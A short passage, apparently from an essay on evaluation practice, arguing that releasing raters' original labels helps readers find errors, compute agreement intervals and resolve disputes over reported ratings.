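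Most of the errors readers can find in published ratings look like ordinary mistakes, and readers can find them only because the researchers published enough detail. The perfect kappas in *CourtGuard* and the mistaken 30% in the STAR study are two examples.

Releasing labels also lets others answer questions the evaluator didn't think of. Klie and colleagues wanted to know how precise the agreement figures in their review were, but couldn't easily calculate intervals because they didn't have the raters' original labels.

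It also makes disputes cheaper to resolve. A developer who doubts Report B can hire an expert to read the 24 responses that divided the panel, and perhaps a sample of the 36 that didn't, whereas one who doubts Report A has to start again with all 1,000.
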